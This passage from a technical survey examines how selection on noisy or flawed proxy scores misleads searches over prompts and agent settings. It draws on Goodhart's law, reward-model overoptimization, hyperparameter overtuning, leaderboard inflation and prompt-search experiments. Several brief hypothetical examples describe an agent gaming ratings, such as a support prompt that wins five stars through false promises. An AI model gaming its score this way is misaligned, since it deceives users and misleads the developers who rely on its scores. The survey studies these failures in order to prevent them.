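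Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives another reason to keep the two steps separate. He compares building a user's priorities into a predictor's training with training the predictor only to report accurate probabilities and applying the priorities afterward. For example, a lender might penalize missed defaults more heavily during training, or might train a neutral predictor and later choose the risk level at which to refuse a loan. Under a condition on the value of information in training, Gans proves that the neutral predictor is at least as good for every later decision, because training on fixed priorities can erase distinctions that no later rule can restore. Building in the priorities can be better if users find it too hard to work out the right rule themselves. The theorem concerns predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, so it doesn't carry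 over directly to agents, but a prompt search likewise can't select for a distinction that the trained agent no longer makes.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The Gaussian model covers only one way a measure can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and each has a counterpart in a search over settings.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus an error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. This is the independent case above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat because Bayesian shrinkage corrects for it. The correction gives an unbiased forecast of the true value but, as with noise, usually doesn't change which candidate wins.

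The extremal variant arises when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. A simple proxy may have been accurate only over the range in which people first checked it, or the relationship may change beyond some point. Such a change can come from faulty measurement, as when wind exceeds what an instrument can handle, or from the underlying process, as when the link between height and wind speed changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Among ordinary support prompts, friendlier ones might help customers explain their problems, but a search that keeps increasing friendliness could reach prompts under which the agent agrees to anything, a failure that no sample of ordinary prompts would have revealed.

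The causal variant arises only when someone intervenes on the score. Two quantities may move together because they share a cause, in which case changing one directly doesn't change the other. Manheim and Garrabrant's clearest example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which adds nothing to their learning. Similarly, a prompt that tells the agent to ask for five stars before closing the chat raises ratings without improving what they are meant to measure.

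In the adversarial variant, an opponent also applies selection. Manheim and Garrabrant model a regulator who selects on M_R = G_R + X, the regulator's goal plus an error. The opponent, knowing this, selects first on M_A = G_A·X, its own goal multiplied by the same error. If the error averages zero, M_A has no correlation with G_A over all possible states, so the opponent's choices look harmless to its rivals and useless to itself. Once the regulator selects high values of M_R, however, the remaining states have mostly positive errors, and among them M_A does correlate with G_A. The opponent's earlier selection then favors its own goal, which it would not have done without the regulator's selection.

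This has the structure of stacked optimization, with training as the earlier selection and the outer search as the later one. But the model assumes a party that anticipates the later selection and wants something else, and ordinary training on ratings doesn't require that foresight. Manheim and Garrabrant's non-causal cobra effect is a closer match. In it, the regulator gives the agent an incentive to raise the regulator's own metric, and the agent's selection pressure then weakens the link between that metric and the goal. A developer who trains on ratings has done this before the prompt search begins.

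### Rare but extreme errors

An error's extreme values can matter more than its typical size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous rather than because both are fairly large.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyze a proxy score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. They model optimization as keeping only outcomes with U above a cutoff t. They prove that if X has a sufficiently heavy tail and V a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the kept outcomes approaches the average over all outcomes as t grows, so the gain from selection tends to zero. If X instead has a very light tail, like that of a normal distribution,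 and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the kept outcomes grows without bound.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several specific combinations, again assuming independence.

| True value | Error | True value under ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
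| Bounded | Power law (heavy-tailed) | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the proxy becomes a better guide |

For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit based on the correlation ρ between the proxy and the goal. Keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Choosing one setting out of 16 keeps the top 6%, so the correlation would have to be about 0.998 to stay within the limit.

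El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation system resembles an outer search. They drew 100,000 values of a single setting, which controls how strongly recommendations react to a user's feedback, and scored each in a model that underestimated how far users' tastes drift toward what they have already seen. The scores had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Yet the value with the highest score (61,099) gave a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best value would have given 56,539. They don't regard this toy example as compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that the value with the highest score can be a very poor choice even when the score correlates strongly with the true goal overall.

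Most scores in a real outer search have a maximum, such as five stars or a 100% pass rate, and a bounded error can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But a rare loophole can have an effect similar to a heavy-tailed error within the range that a search covers. Suppose one setting in 100 opens a loophole that adds 20 points to the score without affecting true value, which has a spread of 2. With 16 candidates, the search has a 15% chance of including a loophole and gains 3.0 points of true value on average. With 256 candidates, the chance is 92%. A setting with the loophole then nearly always wins, mostly regardless of its true value, and the average true gain falls to 1.7. With 4,096 candidates, about 41 have the loophole, and the search picks the best of those, so the true gain rises again to about 4.3 points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical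 calculations with log-normal errors, though they could not prove it and warn that the computations may be unreliable.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether learned reward models look heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. They then used an attack algorithm to search for inputs with extreme rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although the attack could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

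Yet Gao and colleagues found that strong optimization against learned reward models first raises and then lowers the reward from a more accurate model. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent. In their example, the true value V is standard normal, and the error X has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V, but nearly all the very high scores come from mediocre outcomes because only those have errors. The gain in true value therefore approaches zero as optimization gets stronger. For learned rewards, dependence between quality and error currently looks like a better explanation of harmful optimization than heavy tails.

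### Why improvement can turn into decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point geometrically. The agent moves among a finite set of states by choosing actions. Each policy corresponds to a point in a many-dimensional space, whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates. The points that policies can reach form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The proxy reward and the true reward are two directions in this space, and the angle θ between them measures the flaw in the proxy. When θ is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically.

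Optimization starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as θ is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it turns and follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lower the true reward. Each further turn increases the angle between the path and the proxy's direction, and with it the risk that the true reward falls.

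This picture leads to a stopping rule. Let φ be the angle between the path and the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate per unit of movement. The true reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's, so in the worst case it lies at an angle of φ + θ from the path. The true reward then starts to fall when φ + θ passes 90°, or equivalently when cos φ falls below sin θ. If a developer knows that the angle between the rewards is at most 30°, then sin θ is one half, and stopping when the proxy rises at less than half its fastest rate guarantees that the true reward has not begun to fall.

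Karwowski and colleagues tested the account on small artificial problems, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward fell after an initial rise. The stopping rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. It loses this much because it is designed for the worst true reward consistent with θ. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than the developer assumed.

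The proof doesn't transfer to most outer searches. A prompt search jumps between separate candidates and has no direction of steepest ascent, and developers rarely know how often a language-model agent visits each state. The theorem also assumes a fixed environment. A search that adds tools or rearranges the environment changes the shape of the solid, so an angle that was safe during training may not be safe afterward.

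### Measuring how strong the optimization is

All these results depend on how hard the search pushes. Researchers often study this with best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces n outputs and a scorer picks the best. The usual measure of strength is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far the distribution of chosen outputs has moved from the model's original distribution. The standard formula is

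KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. To derive it, give each output a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score. A random output has a uniformly distributed rank, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the chosen output, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/n.

The derivation assumes independent draws from one distribution and a continuous range of scores with no ties. Gao and colleagues, like many others, treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound for language models, because their outputs are discrete. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when repeated outputs are improbable, which holds if n² times the probability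 of the most likely output is far below 1.

If the company's forty prompts were independent drafts from one source, the formula would give at most 2.7 for its search, compared with 1.8 for 16 candidates and 4.5 for 256. These figures describe how far the choice of prompt has moved from a typical draft, but a small change in wording can alter the agent's behavior a great deal or not at all. The formula doesn't apply to an optimizer like GEPA, because it writes new prompts by revising earlier successes instead of drawing them independently.

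For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the more accurate model's reward follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. They chose this curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reward rises until d = α/(2β), then falls. In the Gaussian model, true value changes roughly in proportion to d and never reverses direction, so the fitted βd² term reflects something the Gaussian model leaves out, such as the extremal variant.

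Reinforcement learning produced a differently shaped curve and needed a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare optimization methods. For the same reason, adding the divergence from training to the divergence from a later search wouldn't measure how strongly the whole stack optimizes.

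## Evidence from hyperparameter tuning, leaderboards and live A/B tests

Machine-learning researchers and internet companies chose winners by noisy scores long before anyone searched over prompts for a language-model agent. Their results show how often the optimizer's curse leads to a bad choice and how often it only inflates a score. Nearly all of this evidence concerns luck. None of the studies measured whether a second search made an already trained agent exploit a flaw more.

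### Hyperparameter tuning

Hyperparameters are settings of a learning method that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate. Developers usually try many combinations, score each resulting model on validation data, and keep the best. Ng warned in 1997 that the model with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest true error. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed on synthetic data that tuning can keep improving the validation score while performance on new data gets worse. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) notes that the 2010 paper's evidence from real data was more limited. That evidence came from a flexible version of one method, which seemed to overfit the validation data more than a simpler version did.

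Schneider and colleagues measured how common the problem is, using seven public collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test scores. During a run, the leader, meaning the setting with the best validation score so far, changes several times. They define overtuning as the final leader's test error minus the lowest test error of any leader during the run. Relative overtuning is this difference divided by the largest improvement in test error that any leader achieved over the starting setting. For example, if the starting setting has an error of 20%, an early leader reaches 15%, and the final leader has 16%, then overtuning is 1 point and relative overtuning is 0.2. A relative value above 1 means the final setting has a higher test error than the starting one.

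About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement. But about 10% ended worse than the default or the first setting tried. These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of those runs may have moved from a good default to a worse setting, so the share among all runs could be higher or lower than 10%. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs overtuned and more than 15% ended worse than they began.

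Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each, all on yes-or-no classification tasks, to see what drives overtuning. The results fit the theory of selection under noise. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of any overtuning by 47%, and averaging each score over 25 validation splits instead of one cut them by 38%. Longer searches raised the odds, but only until about three quarters of the budget. Two Bayesian optimizers overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by about a quarter less when they did, so more efficient search was not clearly riskier.

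Reinforcement learning adds another source of luck, the random seed, which is the number that determines a training run's random choices. Two runs with identical hyperparameters but different seeds can produce very different agents. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) compared how tuned settings performed on the seeds used for tuning and on ten new ones. One task was Acrobot, in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm up to a target height. The scores below count the steps the agent needs, up to a limit of 500, so lower is better.

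| Tuning method | Tuning seeds | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB (evolutionary search) | 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| Random search | 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| DEHB | 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 |
| Random search | 10 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

When tuned on one seed, DEHB beat random search on that seed but did much worse on new ones. Tuning on ten seeds removed the gap between tuning and new seeds for random search, but DEHB then came close to failing. Eimer and colleagues suggest that scoring every setting on many seeds makes tuning harder. The averages are also unstable, since the figure of 341.3 has a standard deviation of 183 across tuning runs.

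Tuning was still worthwhile on harder tasks. In six simulated robot and video-game environments, Eimer and colleagues tuned on five seeds and tested on ten others. One method did about five times worse on the test seeds in one game, but DEHB ranked ahead of the hand-tuned settings on average. DEHB used 16 training runs, while the developers of one hand-tuned baseline had used 810.

These studies trained a new model for every setting. An outer search keeps the weights fixed, so random variation in training can't make one prompt look better than another. The closest equivalent is random variation between runs on the same task.

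### A repeatable score that misled a search

A search can also go wrong because its score consistently measures something other than the goal. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) looked for image transformations, short programs that alter training pictures so that a classifier learns more from them. Fully training a network for every candidate was impractical, so they scored each candidate after one epoch, a single pass through the training data, and retrained the ten best from each search strategy for 20 epochs. The brute-force strategy tried 6,000 random combinations of standard operations per dataset. The other four strategies used language models to write either 10 or 270 candidates.

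Brute force had the highest average selection score of the five strategies with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but the lowest average accuracy after retraining. Its best accuracy was 61.2% at one epoch and 81.2% at 20, compared with 47.1% and 87.3% for an off-the-shelf language model that wrote only ten candidates. Across the 43 retrained candidates, the correlation between selection score and final accuracy was −0.02. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it was 0.76, and the strategies finished in nearly the same order as at selection.

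Shrestha and colleagues blame picking the highest of thousands of noisy scores, but their control experiment suggests that luck was not the main cause. They scored the same 6,000 CIFAR-10 transformations with a second type of network, and the two sets of one-epoch scores had a correlation of 0.85. Scores produced by luck alone would not agree across networks. The more likely cause is a specification flaw. Strong random transformations slow early learning, so the one-epoch score probably gave a consistent advantage to transformations that let a network learn quickly at first.

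The experiment can't show how much harm the selection did, because brute force and the language models produced different kinds of candidates, and the researchers didn't retrain a random sample of the brute-force programs for comparison. They also used only one seed. Even so, the best brute-force transformation beat all four ready-made alternatives on CIFAR-10, including no transformation, so searching with a misleading score still did better than not searching.

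### Leaderboards

A public leaderboard works like a search that many developers run together, because the top-scoring entry gets the attention and the customers. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many private variants there and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

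The researchers, several of whom worked for the model developer Cohere, also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the two confidence intervals overlap, but selecting the best score still inflates it. If these are 95% intervals, each rating had a standard error of about 11 points. The better-scoring of two identical copies would then be rated about 6 points too high on average, and the best-scoring of 27 equally good variants about 22 points too high.

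More votes shrink this error. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, estimates a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling toward zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues give larger figures from a simulation, about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena replies that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width and mixes luck with real differences between variants. A developer who picks a truly better variant has made a real improvement, so those differences should not count as error. LMArena's lower figure is the better estimate of luck alone for a model with thousands of votes.

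Testing on the leaderboard also gives a company users' prompts, which it can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out, however, that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge instead of human voters. A company that trained on Arena data and then chose among variants by Arena score would be doing a form of stacked optimization. But Singh and colleagues studied the two steps separately, so their experiment doesn't show whether choosing among variants adds to the effect of the training.

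Benchmarks with fixed tasks don't collect new votes, so their top scores stay inflated. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the inflation from the published results alone.

1. From a benchmark with N tasks, draw a random sample of m tasks with replacement, where m is about N^0.9.
2. Rank all entries on this sample, and record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark.
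3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the excess.
4. Multiply by √(m/N), because a smaller sample produces more noise than the full benchmark, and subtract the result from the top score.

The correction draws fewer than N tasks because the ordinary method, which draws all N, can fail when several entries are nearly tied. Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. It reduced the winner's error from 2.38 points to 0.73, averaged over 14 benchmarks.

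On the full benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 points on one with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair on 500 tasks, correcting for inflation lowers the top score in a February 2026 snapshot from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction.

Entries on SWE-bench Verified combine a model with a harness, so the leaderboard also compares harnesses. Three of the top seven entries use Claude 4.5 Opus, scoring 79.2%, 79.2% and 76.8%. Xu and colleagues place all three in a leading group of 13 entries that 500 tasks are too few to rank. A developer who searches over harnesses on a smaller task set should expect even less certainty. Their analysis also accounts only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes, not for variation between repeated runs,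 test answers that leaked into training data, or submissions tuned to the benchmark.

### Live A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company shows some users the current version of a product and others a changed version, and usually launches the change if the measured gain is statistically significant. According to *MUSE* (2025), Lee and Shen (2018) found in *Winner's Curse* that adding up the measured gains of all launched changes overstates their total gain. They propose estimators that correct this.

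Suppose a change has true effect a, the measurement noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the company launches the change if its measured effect exceeds c. Each test then adds an average of σ·φ((c − a)/σ) to the overstatement of the total gain, where φ is the standard normal density and the average includes tests that don't lead to a launch. If a company tests 100 changes that have no effect and launches those with a measured gain above 1.645σ, about five will pass. Their measured gains will average about 2.1σ, so the company will report a total gain of about 10σ when the true total is zero.

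*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) adds that this bias would persist even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited number of users, because each additional winner is also chosen partly by luck.

The right correction for a large measured gain depends on the distribution of true effects. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies the case in which most of the total benefit comes from a few rare, very successful changes. Their 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, reports this pattern at Microsoft's search engine Bing. If the distribution's tails are not too fat, a few large, precise experiments are best. If they are very fat, many small experiments are better, because even a small test will reveal an enormous success.

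Fat tails also change the shrinkage formula described earlier. Suppose one change in 100 has an effect of 10 points, the rest have no effect, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The normal model would shrink a measured gain of 10 points to 2.1, although the gain is almost certainly real. It would shrink a measured gain of 4 points only to 0.9, although that gain is almost certainly due to noise.

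If an outer search occasionally finds a far better harness, it would resemble this case, and its largest gains would deserve more trust than under the normal model. But an exceptional gain may also come from a loophole in the score, and a larger A/B test that uses the same score would not reveal it.

### Why heavily reused test sets have held up

Selection on noisy scores is not always as harmful as in the worst tuning runs. Researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for years when *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) retested a wide range of models on new pictures collected by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, and gains on the old set went with even larger gains on the new one. The paper concluded that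 accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder, not because the test set had been reused.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, offers a more direct comparison. Contestants see their scores on a public test set throughout a contest, but a private set that counts only once decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

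Test set size explains part of this. For K models or prompts fixed in advance and n tasks that are each scored pass or fail, the largest overestimate of a pass rate is on average at most √(ln K/(2n)). This limit is 0.8 percentage points for 1,000 models tested on the 50,000 images researchers usually use to compare ImageNet models, and 23 points for 1,000 prompts tested on 64 tasks.

Similarity between models also helps. Models that succeed and fail on mostly the same pictures share most of their luck, and shared luck doesn't affect their ranking. Another proposed reason is that a score gives less information about the correct label when a picture can belong to any of 1,000 classes than when the answer is yes or no. Consistent with this, Schneider and colleagues found more overtuning in two-class problems than in problems with many classes. Many agent benchmarks grade each task as pass or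 fail, but the agent usually has to produce a long solution, so it is unclear whether these benchmarks are more like two-class or many-class problems.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

The formula above assumes that nobody uses earlier scores to design later candidates. If someone does, the error can be much larger. Suppose a contestant submits 400 files of random yes-or-no guesses to a contest with 1,000 hidden labels. The luckiest file will score about 55%. If the contestant instead flips every answer in the files that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 400 files on each question, the combined file will score about 69% on the hidden labels and 50% on new ones. Prompt optimizers also use past scores to decide what to try next, though they aren't designed to exploit their test sets.

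In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a reusable holdout that limits what each answer reveals about the holdout data.

1. The analyst may examine the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through an algorithm, which has a tolerance and a limited budget.
2. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as the average score of a new candidate.
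3. The algorithm computes it on both sets and compares the difference with the tolerance, after adding random noise.
4. If the difference is small, the algorithm returns the training-set value. The analyst learns only that this value was about right.
5. If the difference is large, the algorithm returns the holdout value with some noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
6. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

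The noise ensures that no single holdout example has much influence on any answer, so the analyst can't gradually learn the holdout set's peculiarities. Only questions on which the analyst has overfitted the training set use up the budget. If there are few of these, the number of questions for which the analyst can get accurate answers grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set.

Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler mechanism, *The Ladder*, for public contests. The organizer chooses a step size η and then handles each submission in turn.

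1. The organizer scores the submission on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the best displayed score by more than η, the organizer displays the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise the contestant sees the old best score again.

With a step of 6 points, few if any of the 400 random files would change the displayed score, so the contestant would not know which ones to reverse. For k submissions and n labels, Blum and Hardt prove that a suitable step keeps the displayed score within (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true score of the best submission so far, up to a constant factor. This bound depends on k only through the logarithm, even if contestants react to every result.

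Both mechanisms need a fairly large test set. With 64 pass-or-fail tasks, a typical score has a standard error of about 6 points, so a step large enough to hide differences due to luck would also hide most real improvements to a prompt. Both mechanisms also only keep the measured score close to the long-run proxy score, so neither would prevent the search from choosing a support prompt that gets five-star ratings by making false promises.

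## Controlled experiments on prompt search

If the result of a prompt search depends heavily on luck, the winning prompt should do worse on new tasks than on the tasks used to select it. Hu and Tang tested this in October 2026 by having language models with fixed weights rewrite their own instructions and scoring the results on 600 held-out items.

Most experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. In TREC, the model classifies questions by the type of answer they require, using 50 labels. In Banking77, it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. Each search started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question", and ran for 20 generations.

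1. The model sees the current instruction, a description of the task and four items it got wrong, and writes four new instructions.
2. A program scores each new instruction on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stay the same for the whole run.
3. Under greedy acceptance, the best of the four replaces the current instruction if it scores higher.

Hu and Tang first did three exploratory runs per configuration. The failures shown to the model came from the selection set, so a larger set gave the model more varied examples as well as more reliable scores. They then wrote down five hypotheses and ran a pre-registered study with eight new runs per configuration and 600 new held-out items. This time the failures came from a separate pool of 256 items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

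### Most rewrites did harm

In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, including those the search rejected, on the held-out items. On TREC, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites beat the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task. The average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. These figures changed little when a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the smallest model.

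Small selection sets did not reliably separate helpful rewrites from harmful ones. With 16 items, the best-scoring rewrite kept only 1 to 51% of its lead over the average rewrite when tested on other items. The shrinkage formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.06 across nine combinations of model, task and software, but its inputs came from the same data.

### Real gains and apparent gains

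The pre-registered searches with greedy acceptance gave these results, in percentage points. Inflation is again the selection score minus the held-out score.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
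| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058). With 16 items, inflation also grew during a run, from about 8 points in the first three generations to about 14 in the second half.

Larger selection sets produced better instructions on TREC. On GSM8K, the advantage was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, too small to distinguish from noise. More accurate scoring helps only if the search has found better instructions to choose from, and no version of the search gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K. On Banking77, the search with 16 selection items produced no real improvement, even though its selection score rose by 12.5 points.

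One worrying result did not replicate. In the exploratory runs on Banking77, searches with 16 items lowered held-out accuracy by 5.4 points, which looked like the steady decline that is theoretically possible when most rewrites are harmful. In the pre-registered runs, the average loss was 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.7, and only four of the eight runs ended below their starting point. The evidence for overstatement is therefore much stronger than the evidence for decline.

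Lock-in may have prevented a decline in Hu and Tang's searches. It occurs when the current instruction scored well partly by luck on items that the search reuses, which makes it harder to beat. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first generation exceeded the true gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the theory predicts for fresh items. For changes accepted after the first one, the excess was only 5.2 points, while the theory predicted 9.7.

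Drawing new selection items every generation removes this hurdle. In an exploratory test on TREC with 64 items, doing so doubled the number of accepted changes but reduced the final gain from 21.3 points to 14.4. The test covered one setting with three runs, and the searches with fresh items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fresh selection items will improve the final prompt.

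Companies usually tune prompts that already work fairly well. To imitate this, Hu and Tang started the newer Qwen3.5-4B model from the final instruction of one of its earlier runs. With 16 selection items, accuracy on those items rose by an average of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points on the selection items and 4.6 and 2.0 on held-out data. Hu and Tang added four of these eight runs after seeing the results of the other four, so the combined figures are exploratory.

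### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also ran two published prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. Each GEPA run had a budget of 1,000 scored attempts, and MIPROv2 ran 24 trials on the full selection set. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Optimizer and task | Selection items | Measured gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
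| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, GEPA's measured gain on TREC was twice its real gain. On GSM8K, where the model already solved 95% of problems, GEPA with 16 items appeared to gain 6.2 points but actually lost 0.9. The original GEPA paper reported gains on separate test questions, so these results do not cast doubt on them.

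GEPA's held-out gains did not grow with the size of the selection set. A larger set allows less search at a fixed budget, and after 1,000 attempts GEPA had found only three candidates with 256 items. Hu and Tang extended the runs to 2,250 attempts, after which GEPA had 91 candidates with 16 items and nine with 256. The held-out gains on TREC were still similar, at 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256.

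With fewer items, GEPA's broader search and its less reliable choice of prompt probably offset each other. In the shorter TREC runs with 16 items, GEPA found at least one prompt that scored 4.9 points higher on the held-out set than the prompt it returned. With 256 items, the difference was 0.2 points. Some of the 4.9 points must be luck, because Hu and Tang picked the better prompt by taking the highest of about a dozen held-out scores.

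MIPROv2 gives a cleaner test of how candidates are chosen, because it drew almost the same candidate instructions whatever the size of the selection set. On TREC, the larger set doubled the real gain and did better in all five pairs of runs, but it required sixteen times as much scoring. On Banking77 with 16 items, MIPROv2 returned prompts that were slightly worse on average than the starting one (by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.9). In three of its ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting prompt.

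### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Most rewrites are harmful, so a search might do better if it required stronger evidence before accepting one. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with several stricter rules.

- The McNemar test looks only at items that exactly one of the two instructions gets right, and accepts the new instruction if it wins significantly more of them.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
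- The calibrated rule applies the Bayes threshold, using an earlier pilot run to estimate how good rewrites are on average and how much they vary.

The calibrated rule worked well on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, greedy acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The calibrated rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. However, 59% of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

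This advantage disappeared in complete pre-registered runs with 16 items. The calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.3 to +0.1, so a sizable benefit in these settings is unlikely. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2. The McNemar test reduced performance on TREC by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. With so few items, it accepts a rewrite only if at least five answers improve, even when none gets worse, and it accepted three changes in 32 runs.

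Strict rules can therefore reject the first few rewrites, which produce much of the real gain on TREC. The calibrated rule also assumes fresh items, but these searches reused items, so lock-in was already making rewrites harder to accept.

Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, reached a more favorable verdict on strict acceptance. PACE treats each comparison as a series of bets.

1. It starts with a wealth of 1 and compares the current prompt with a new one on the same problems, skipping those that both get right or both get wrong.
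2. On each remaining problem, it bets half its wealth that the new prompt is the one that gets it right. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it.
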